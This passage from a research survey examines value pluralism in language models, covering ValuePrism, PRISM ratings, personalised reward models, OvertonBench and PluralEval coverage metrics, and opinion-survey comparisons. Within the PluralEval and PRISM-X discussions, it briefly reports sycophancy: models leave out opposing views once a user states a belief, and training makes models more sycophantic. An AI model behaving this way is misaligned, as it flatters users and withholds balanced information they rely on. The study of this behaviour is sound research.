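The verdict formula had more mixed results. On one set of moral stories, it agreed with the recorded judgment 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always giving the most common answer. On a collection of social norms, it scored 48 percent, barely above the 47 percent for always giving the most common answer. A small statistical correction to the verdicts raised the score on social norms to 63 percent. Kaleido's output apparently contained useful information about these norms, but the formula combined it badly.

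The most interesting test for pluralism is whether Kaleido can detect controversy. If the items on a list support different verdicts, people who weigh them differently should reach different conclusions. Entropy measures how evenly Kaleido's verdict is spread over the three outcomes, and it is highest when they are equally likely. A verdict of 95, 3 and 2 percent has an entropy of about 0.3 bits, while the verdict of 33, 54 and 13 percent on the lie has about 1.4 bits, close to the maximum of 1.6. Sorensen and colleagues ran Kaleido on moral scenarios from another research group, which had designed 687 to be clear-cut and 680 to be ambiguous. They also ran it on social norms for which crowdworkers had estimated how many people would agree. In both cases, situations with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido's training had included no labels for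 either.

### The limits of annotations written by a model

An obvious objection is that this approach is circular, because GPT-4 wrote the training data and the relevance task rewards Kaleido for predicting what GPT-4 would list. A high score on held-out ValuePrism items, such as 81 percent for valence, shows only that Kaleido has learned the patterns in GPT-4's output. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk that these patterns reflect the values of majority groups. They chose GPT-4 because it was cheap, at about $1,000 for the whole dataset, and because they found that it listed more considerations than people usually do.

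The checks with people answer part of the objection. People accepted most of the items and preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's. People also produced the judgments in ETHICS, without GPT-4. The entropy result is especially hard to explain if the lists are arbitrary. It seems safe to conclude that by 2023 a language model could list most of the considerations Americans find reasonable in an everyday moral situation and usually tell which side each favours.

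None of these results shows how any group weighs the considerations. High entropy indicates that people may disagree about a lie, but not who will defend it or how many. A model could get every valence right and still fail to predict whether nurses, Texans or Buddhists put honesty before kindness. ValuePrism therefore tests an ability that a model would need to be steered to a group, but does not test the steering itself.

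The same few thousand values describe all 31,000 situations, but this is weak evidence for a single value space, because one model wrote all the annotations, using one vocabulary and one set of instructions. Like scoring everyone on Schwartz's ten values, this would hide any group that organises its values differently. The survey responses that did not fit into values, rights and duties are a small sign that this may happen.

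### Later uses

Researchers have continued to build on ValuePrism, and sometimes overstate how much of its content comes from people. Fu and colleagues train models to cover several views in one reply, and use ValuePrism's items as those views. They call the items "human reference perspectives", although they also state that a machine generated them and people reviewed them. Where removing repeats left only three or four items for a situation, they had another language model write more, and people checked the additions. They too warn that the data may favour majority groups.

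Their results also provide some evidence that training on a model's lists of considerations can help a model cover different views on questions outside the dataset. On a separate benchmark that measures this coverage for social and political questions, a model with eight billion parameters scored 0.34 when they only prompted it to give several perspectives. After training on the revised ValuePrism data, it scored 0.43 without such a prompt. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 with one.

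Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, wanted to predict how different raters would judge the same case. ValuePrism has no raters or demographic information, so they treated each value, right or duty as if it were a person. A rater called "honesty", for instance, judges every action by whether honesty supports it. They then tried to sort these raters into a few clusters that judge alike. In an American opinion survey, two clusters kept about half of the usable information about individual raters, but clustering worked much less well on ValuePrism. They suggest that its roughly 4,000 different values are hard to categorise, though they accept that their method may have missed the best clusters. Either way, the result concerns single values, and real people, who hold many values at once, might still fall into a few types. Whether the same data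 can steer a model's judgments is a separate question.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) use the valence labels to study disagreement between annotators. They had a language model assign each label to one or more of Schwartz's ten values, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with 95 percent of the assignments. A model given the values assigned to each label predicted the labels better than one trained only on the majority label for each situation, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.72 on a standard measure where guessing gives 0.5. Parappan and Henao take results like this as support for the view that disagreement often comes from different underlying values.

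That conclusion needs qualifying for ValuePrism. GPT-4 wrote each label about a named value, so we would expect the kind of value to help predict the label. When "honesty opposes" and "well-being supports" appear under the same lie, they show a conflict between considerations rather than a disagreement between people. Likewise, the minority labels are the less common labels in GPT-4's list, so predicting them well does not show that a model represents a minority of people.

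To learn how people weigh values, researchers need to observe choices in which the values conflict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does this with an unrelated medical benchmark that is also called VALUEPRISM. Each of its 50 cases offers two clinical actions, and choosing either one gives up something on one of four values (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) to gain on another. A series of choices is therefore evidence of which values the chooser puts first. The 31,000 everyday situations could serve the same purpose if people from known groups judged the actions themselves as well as whether the listed considerations were reasonable.

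## People rating model replies: the PRISM dataset

PRISM, a separate dataset from ValuePrism, comes closer to showing how people weigh values because it records which model replies particular people liked. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial topics. The participants rated the replies, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can test whether knowing something about a person helps predict that person's judgments.

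### From survey to rating

English-speaking crowdworkers took part in late 2023. Kirk and colleagues matched samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 country-specific studies for the rest of the world. Outside the UK and the US, the dataset covers many countries but few people in each. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, counts nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. The full sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

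*Drift* (2025) reproduces part of the profile of one participant, user1008. She is a Christian woman in the United States, aged 45 to 54, who works full-time and uses language models every day. The survey stage collected these details and a short description of her values. It also asked participants to write instructions for how an AI should behave, and to rate on sliders how important various attributes of a model were to them. The slider on whether a model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26, so people evidently disagree about whether they want this. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged above 85.

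The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that represented the participant's values, and two were about something controversial where the participant lived. Up to four models, instructed to stay within 50 words, answered each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see.

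Suppose user1008 scored four replies 80, 65, 40 and 15 (invented numbers). The dataset would store each score with her message, the reply and her identifier. Only the model that scored 80 would continue the conversation, giving her two alternative replies to rate at each later turn. Afterwards she would rate the winning reply on the attributes from the survey, rate how much each attribute mattered to her choice, and comment in her own words.

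Researchers usually turn such ratings into pairs, so her four ratings become six statements that she preferred one reply to another. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply y a score r(y) and estimates that

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73 percent. A pooled reward model scores replies the same way for every user, while a personalised one scores them differently for each user. The usual measure of success is the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the user did.

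### Who is asked, and who is left out

In their first case study, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and looked for links between these topics and participants' gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11 percent of the links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and participants from the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region. But most topics attracted a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" This makes PRISM a good source of contested questions, and OvertonBench, a benchmark of how many viewpoints a reply covers, uses it as one.

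The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since even random samples of 100 participants produced noisy rankings. Rankings also varied by topic, with the open model Zephyr doing well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showing the opposite pattern.

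The third case study is about people left out of a sample. The researchers repeatedly took a small group, picked the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited a wider population. In the US, models chosen by groups of 100 men tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. Models chosen by groups of 100 white people suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited people who were not white less well. No model suited most people. When the US favourite appeared beside three other models, participants chose it at most 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

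### How much personal information helps

A pooled reward model orders about two-thirds of PRISM's pairs correctly. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64 percent on 278 people whose ratings were not used in training. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reached 65.8 percent with a simple model of features such as length and relevance. Neither model uses information about the person, so a personalised model's accuracy is evidence that it has learned something about an individual only if it beats this level, rather than 50 percent.

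Demographic attributes have done little or nothing to improve predictions of which replies participants prefer. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with language models, accuracy fell by 0.55 points. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two replies a PRISM participant would prefer, using pairs on which other model judges had disagreed. Telling the models the participant's demographics raised accuracy by 3.3 points for a Llama model with three billion parameters and by 1.3 points for one with eight billion, but lowered it by 0.5 points for one with 70 billion.

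Examples of a participant's own past choices helped the largest model more, raising it from 54.4 to 57.8 percent. But pooled reward models trained on PRISM ratings scored 62 to 64 percent on the same test, and adding written descriptions of each user changed those scores by about a point at most, sometimes lowering them. Chen and colleagues found no detectable improvement from adding participants' stated priorities or from training on the people with the most similar priorities. The most helpful personal information, comments from a participant's other conversations, gained 0.13 points, while a more flexible pooled model with no personal information gained 1.11.

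Pooled models do well partly because people reward the same features of style. A reply one standard deviation longer than its competitors scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal, and refusals and disclaimers lowered the score. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and found that the strongest predictor of whether they ranked a pair of replies correctly was which language models had written the two replies. Participants' characteristics mattered only modestly. A reward model can learn that people like long, compliant answers that resemble a popular chatbot's without learning anything about their values.

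Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ a good deal in how much they reward length. But when they split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weight on each feature separately for each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations with real differences of the estimated size produced correlations about as low, so this result doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing. A typical record of six conversations is too short to establish even a person's taste for long answers. The researchers also found that participants who prioritized an attribute in the survey gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found strong on it, which is one sign of something closer to values.

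Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people themselves. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, 92 percent of whom still agreed with the instructions for an AI that they had written in 2023. Each participant compared four Llama-based models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings, with an adjustment for each user | 31.8% |
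| Trained on pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Model prompted with the user's profile | 17.7% |

After whole conversations, people rated the individually adjusted model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Personalising through prompts did worse than not personalising, although the shorter replies it produced explain much of the gap. Prompts with demographics alone averaged 52, prompts that added a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59, and the individually adjusted model averaged 65. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on many people's ratings, and some of it is dubious because training also made the models more sycophantic.

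Some of the error in predicting individuals comes from the ratings themselves. In the same experiment, participants both rated and ranked the four conversations, and their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model only 68.8 percent of the time. Given a participant's profile and the transcripts, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1 percent of the time, better than chance but well below the participants' own consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings do not express a preference, because people often make up an answer on the spot when a question is unfamiliar. To the extent that this is right, even a perfect model of someone's values would mispredict many of their ratings.

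### Choosing among the replies on offer

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would reduce the noise, but people could still choose only among the replies the models produced. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four replies are secular, a believer and an atheist may both pick the warmest, in which case the data will not show their disagreement.

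The toy model of group priorities makes this precise. With w_i as one person's weights and v_i as a reply's effect on each value, the difference in support for two replies is

support(y) − support(y′) = Σ w_i · (v_i(y) − v_i(y′))

If the two replies do equally little for religious faith, the term for faith is zero whatever its weight, so no number of such comparisons can show how much faith matters to the person.

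Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow the range of model replies is. They surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about replies to 60 everyday prompts, with the replies selected to express different values. Most of the replies varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 current models answered the same prompts in English, their replies were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41 percent of people's positions. A set of four replies from one model included a traditional reply only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented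 reply 30 percent of the time.

They then tested the consequences on PRISM's own prompts. GPT-4o stood in for a person with a given value, such as tradition, by choosing whichever reply expressed that value better, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the untrained ones in little more than half of comparisons, versus about 70 to 90 percent with a wider set of replies. GPT-4o is an imperfect stand-in, and it agreed with hand labels only 86 percent of the time on one dimension and 78 percent on the other. But it made the choices in every condition, so the replies probably caused the difference.

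The researchers widened the range of replies by changing only the prompt. They asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply in a set makes a similar one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30 to 53 percent. The models could therefore already write such replies, so default behaviour is a poor guide to what a model can represent.

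Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant contributed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same replies. This is rarely possible in PRISM, because participants chose their own prompts.

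### Looking for individuals in wider data

If narrow replies and short records were the only obstacles, individual differences should be easier to find in Community Alignment. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for them with a reward model that gives user u's score for reply y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w + d_u)

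Here e(x, y) is an existing reward model's vector representation of the prompt and reply, and V contains a few directions in that vector space. Everyone shares the weights w, and d_u is one user's departure from them. Setting every d_u to zero gives a pooled model, which changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 English-language participants with a median of 225 pairs each. Similarly, in PRISM, scores fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than scores fitted to someone else did.

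The method does find individual preferences when they are strong. For artificial users with opposed tastes, a user's own scores outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points, and adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the data encode differently. The existing reward model may also have discarded value distinctions before the method could use them. They add that a data-processing bug affected the higher accuracies published for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, so some apparent successes in this field need rechecking.

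Demographic differences in Community Alignment can also mislead. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and they did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Education level may therefore have mainly indicated how the researchers recruited them, rather than a difference in preferences between educational groups.

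This evidence suggests that models that predict ratings have learned mostly what people like in common. It gives weak support to the first of the four premises about steering, since a model that tracks a person's values should predict better from that person's record than from a stranger's. The models may still represent those values, because the same kinds of model write traditional or secular replies when asked. A sharper test would measure people's values separately, then show them replies that express different values but match in length and style.

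## Measuring how many viewpoints a reply covers

People can like a reply that leaves out their own opinion, so PRISM's ratings don't measure how many viewpoints a reply covers. To measure that, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people how well replies from eight models represented their views (*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*). Their benchmark, OvertonBench, scores a model by the share of viewpoints its replies cover.

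### How OvertonBench works

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a dataset on how politically biased people find model replies. The other 45 come from PRISM and deal with subjects such as religion, family and work ("Is piracy theft?"). The 1,208 participants lived in the United States and resembled its population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each took three questions, which gives about 60 people per question. For each question, a participant did three things:

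1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. rated one reply from each of the eight models, from 1 to 5, on how far it represented that view;
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm adapted from the discussion platform Polis groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The algorithm compares two people only on statements that both voted on, and the researchers chose the number of groups that separated people most cleanly. An advantage of this method is that no language model decides which opinions are the same. A model did play a small part, writing some statements for the PRISM questions because the first participants had too few to vote on.

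People approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the groups hold different views. But some difference was inevitable, because the algorithm grouped people by these same votes.

A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4. The coverage of model M's reply to question x is

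coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) Σ c(y)

where W(x) is the set of viewpoints found for the question, and c(y) is 1 if the reply covers viewpoint y and 0 if it does not. The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted variant replaces the equal weights with p(y), the share of participants who hold each viewpoint:

weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ p(y) · c(y)

One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants fell into six groups by viewpoint. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered the views of two groups, those who wanted stricter laws (about 61 percent of participants) and those with a mixed position (about 5 percent). Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

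The two versions can differ much more sharply. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, but Llama's four were held by 86 percent of participants and Claude's by only 7 percent, or one person per viewpoint. When only one person holds a viewpoint, a single rating decides whether a reply covers it, and it is doubtful whether an opinion held by one person in 60 belongs in the Overton window.

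The rule can be too strict for large groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define coverage in principle by whether a majority of a viewpoint's holders feel represented. Suppose six of ten holders rate a reply 5 and the other four rate it 2. Most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so the viewpoint counts as missed. The researchers also tried thresholds between 3.6 and 3.9, which changed some models' ranks but not the top three.

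### What the eight models covered

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores averaged 0.39. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 0.42, and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, at 0.35. Only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the typical reply covered more than one viewpoint but still missed most of them.

The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models often missed the most popular view because people in a large group may disagree about whether a reply represents them, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach.

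If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, so different models evidently leave out different views. This figure is somewhat inflated, because a viewpoint held by only one person then needs just one high rating in eight attempts.

No model was the most pluralistic on every subject. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest (0.36) and DeepSeek V3 lowest (0.22). On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.49), and o4-mini scored significantly below average (0.40).

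Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with Model Slant's measure of political bias, using the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. All seven models had negative slant scores, which indicate a lean towards Democratic views, so a higher score means a reply closer to neutral. The correlation between slant score and coverage was −0.41, meaning that the more neutral models tended to cover fewer viewpoints. A model can seem neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer, which would explain the pattern. But with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

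The eight models were current in early 2025 and are now several generations old. To score newer ones without repeating the study, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a reply, given that person's written opinion and their ratings of other replies. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for using the person's average rating of the other replies.

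The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores on the political questions. That figure overstates how well the two agree, because the researchers replaced human ratings with automated scores for only one model at a time. The other seven models kept their human ratings, so most of each ranking was bound to match. When all eight models are ranked by their automated scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The automated scores rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

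The automated scores for newer models are therefore rough. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. Fu and colleagues report 0.44 for GPT-5.4, but they used a different judge, an adjusted version of the benchmark and a prompt that asked for several perspectives, so the higher score does not show that models have improved. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' project page still lists only the original eight models.

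### Why coverage needs validity

OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity, which is the share of a reply's views that people hold. A reply to the gun-control question could therefore get a perfect score by listing 20 positions, including the six that participants held, and a reader couldn't tell which 14 to ignore. Wu and Bodhwani add that an evaluator has to remove paraphrases before counting, or a reply can look broader by restating the same view in different words.

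*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested language models on texts built from structured online debates and Reddit discussions. The models tended to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contained. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion. A model with these weaknesses, if used as a judge, could credit a reply for a view that the reply mentions only to dismiss.

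*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) measures both coverage and validity. Its framework, PluralEval, takes viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A language model splits the comments into single opinions, which the framework clusters and summarises. The researchers ask the model under test for, say, ten opinions on the same topic in one reply, and use another model to match them to the thread's clusters. Recall is the share of clusters matched and corresponds to coverage. Precision is the share of the tested model's opinions that match a cluster and corresponds to validity.

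The main finding, which concerns models' tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy), is that coverage fell when the user's message revealed a belief, mostly because the models left out opposing views. The models also got worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one check on threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the more upvoted of two opinions 77.4 percent of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent after one that stated a belief.

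PluralEval's absolute scores are less reliable than these comparisons. When two people checked 100 of the automated matches, they agreed with the matcher 80 percent of the time, and most of its errors treated related but different opinions as the same. That inflates both coverage and validity. But a reasonable opinion counts as invalid if nobody posted it. Reddit users are also unrepresentative, as a reviewer of the paper objected, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit.

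Expert subjects may be harder for models. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' feedback on proposed US federal regulations with the public's comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched a real comment. The models criticised proposals broadly, without the citations, technical detail and first-hand experience found in human comments. Most models also agreed more with government bodies than with labour unions.

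These benchmarks define viewpoints differently. OvertonBench defines a viewpoint as a group of like-minded voters, and PluralEval defines it as a cluster of single opinions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) treats a perspective as the combination of points that a reviewer raises. Two people who both want stricter gun laws, one to prevent suicides and the other to prevent school shootings, might share a viewpoint under the first definition but not the others. Coverage scores therefore can't be compared across benchmarks.

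### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can also use an automated measure of coverage as a training reward. Fu and colleagues did this with the machine-written considerations in ValuePrism as the reference views. The model lists its perspectives and then summarises them in prose. A separate program compares every listed perspective with every reference view. It matches a pair if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. It then removes both from further matching so that one vague perspective can't match several reference views.

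A reply can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness (the share of its perspectives that are not near-duplicates) and 0.2 for following the format. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer and more repetitive while coverage stayed about the same. The reward does not penalise a distinct view that matches no reference, so the method does not train for validity.

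Fu and colleagues measured how strongly a reply implied each reference view, on a scale from 0 to 100, using ValuePrism situations held back from training. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 21 by default, 27 when asked for several perspectives and 47 after training. GPT-5.4 averaged 39 when asked for several perspectives. Training's gains over prompting were smaller on OvertonBench, where the viewpoints come from people, at 0.09 for the same model and 0.03 for a three-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement on ValuePrism probably came from the model learning which considerations GPT-4 tends to list and how it words them.

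### A human baseline

It isn't clear that a person could write a reply that scores 1.0 on OvertonBench. A score of 0.39 is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, make such a comparison for open-ended writing. They asked five open models for uses of a rope, lists of ten unrelated words and short Harry Potter stories. They represented every text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and counted a human response as covered if a model's response lay within a set distance of it. They applied the same test to a second, equally large sample of human responses.

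| Task | Models, low temperature | Models, high temperature | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of a rope | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Harry Potter stories | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Raising a model's temperature makes it choose unlikely words more often. This widened coverage on all three tasks but lowered the share of model responses that resembled any human response, from 97 to 92 percent for uses of a rope. The second human sample scored 90 percent, so the higher temperature did not make the models' responses stranger than people's. The human responses the models missed were mostly unusual ones. Pooling the five models' outputs increased coverage, but by less with each model added, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample.

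These tasks have little to do with values, and the models are small. The story comparison is also uneven, because the human texts are excerpts that fans wrote for one another, while the models wrote complete stories from a one-line prompt. But a human baseline would be just as useful in tests about values. Researchers could ask people to write the most inclusive reply they can to each OvertonBench question, then have participants rate these replies alongside the models' replies.

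### Missing from the reply or missing from the model

A reply might fail to cover a view because the model can't express it, because the model leaves it out unless asked, or because the reply presents it so briefly or unsympathetically that its holders don't feel represented. Only the first cause would mean that the model lacks the view, and OvertonBench can't distinguish it from the other two because it tests one default reply.

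There is good evidence that models often leave out views they can express. Mundada and colleagues found that the same models gave fewer of the opposing views when the user had stated a belief than when the user had not. Fu and colleagues raised coverage by asking for several perspectives. In the work on Community Alignment, asking one model for replies with diverse values quadrupled the share of sets of replies that included traditional values. Post-training also tends to narrow the variety of a model's answers, which suggests that some missing views were easier to obtain from the base model.

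Other results suggest that prompting has limits. Even when asked for several perspectives, GPT-5.4 covered less than half of OvertonBench's viewpoints, according to the automated judge. Spangher and colleagues found that assigning personas to models did not remove the skew in their feedback on regulations. Neither result shows that the models lack the missing views, since a single reply has limited room and a persona may be a poor way to draw out specialised knowledge. Fu and colleagues' training results don't settle the question either, because before applying the reward they trained their models on 16,000 examples from a larger model, which may have taught the models new views as well as drawing out old ones.

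A better experiment would put the same OvertonBench question to one model in three ways. The first prompt would be the plain question, and the second would ask for every reasonable view. The third would name one uncovered position at a time, without its reasons, and ask for the best case for it. People who hold each view would rate all the replies without knowing which prompt produced them. They would also rate a bare restatement of their position, to check that they weren't giving high ratings just for seeing it repeated. Finally, they would rate a case written by someone who shares their position, to show what rating is achievable.

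Suppose the reply to the plain question covers two of six views, the reply to the request for every view covers four, and the replies to the individual requests bring the total to five. Then the model could express three of the four views that its default reply left out. If people who hold the sixth view rated the human-written case for it above 4 and the model's case well below that, the model probably lacks something that matters to them. Repeating the experiment on the model's base version would help show whether post-training removed what is missing. The prompt would include example answers, because base models follow instructions poorly.

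## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys

Coverage tests check whether a reply includes a view, however few people hold it. Opinion surveys also record how common each view is, so researchers use them to test distributional pluralism. They ask a model a survey's questions and compare how often it gives each answer with how often people gave it. The match may be poor because the model lacks accurate information about what people think, or because it has that information but gives the same answer every time. Only the first cause would be evidence against the idea that the model has learned how people's values differ.

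### How a questionnaire becomes a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions built from 15 Pew Research Center polls of American adults. The questions cover topics from abortion to automation, and thousands of people answered each poll. For every question, the researchers calculated how the answers split in the whole sample and in 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

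The researchers showed the model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.27, C 0.135 and D 0.045, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other tokens. Dividing each figure by 0.9, their total, gives a split of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The researchers analysed refusals separately because "refused" is not a point on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all".

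*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. By default, the Anthropic model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

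The model could still be far from American opinion on a particular question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to the economy. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

Survey designers wrote these questions for people, and both teams warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would write in a conversation. Santurkar and colleagues also advise against trying to maximise a model's OpinionQA score, since a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

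### Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance

GlobalOpinionQA measures the gap between a model and a population with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Imagine that someone draws one answer, from either the model or the survey with equal probability, and asks you to guess which it came from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives you about its source. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The distance is the square root of the divergence:

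JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

Both this measure and total variation distance ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1, although the first is closer. For this reason, OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. With four options, all of the first model's probability must move one step and all of the second's must move three, so their distances are 1 and 3. Santurkar and colleagues convert this distance, W, into a score of 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options. The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

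Like total variation distance, these two distances can be small even when a model never gives an answer that some people give. Suppose responses to a survey question with three ordered options split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three hypothetical models compare with this split as follows.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
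| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The top model never gives the answer chosen by one respondent in ten, yet its OpinionQA score would be 0.95, the same as the middle model's. The Jensen-Shannon distance separates these two models, because an answer given only by the model or only by the respondents identifies its source with certainty. But the bottom model has a slightly larger distance than the top one, even though it gives all three answers. Evaluators therefore still need a separate check for missing answers, especially when they average the distances over a thousand questions.

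### What post-training does to the answers

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine base and post-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. OpenAI's most heavily post-trained model, text-davinci-003, was further from the public than the base model davinci. It typically gave one option a probability above 99 percent, even on questions that divide people. Its choices tended to be the most common answers among liberals and moderates, so it would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if only the most common answers were compared.

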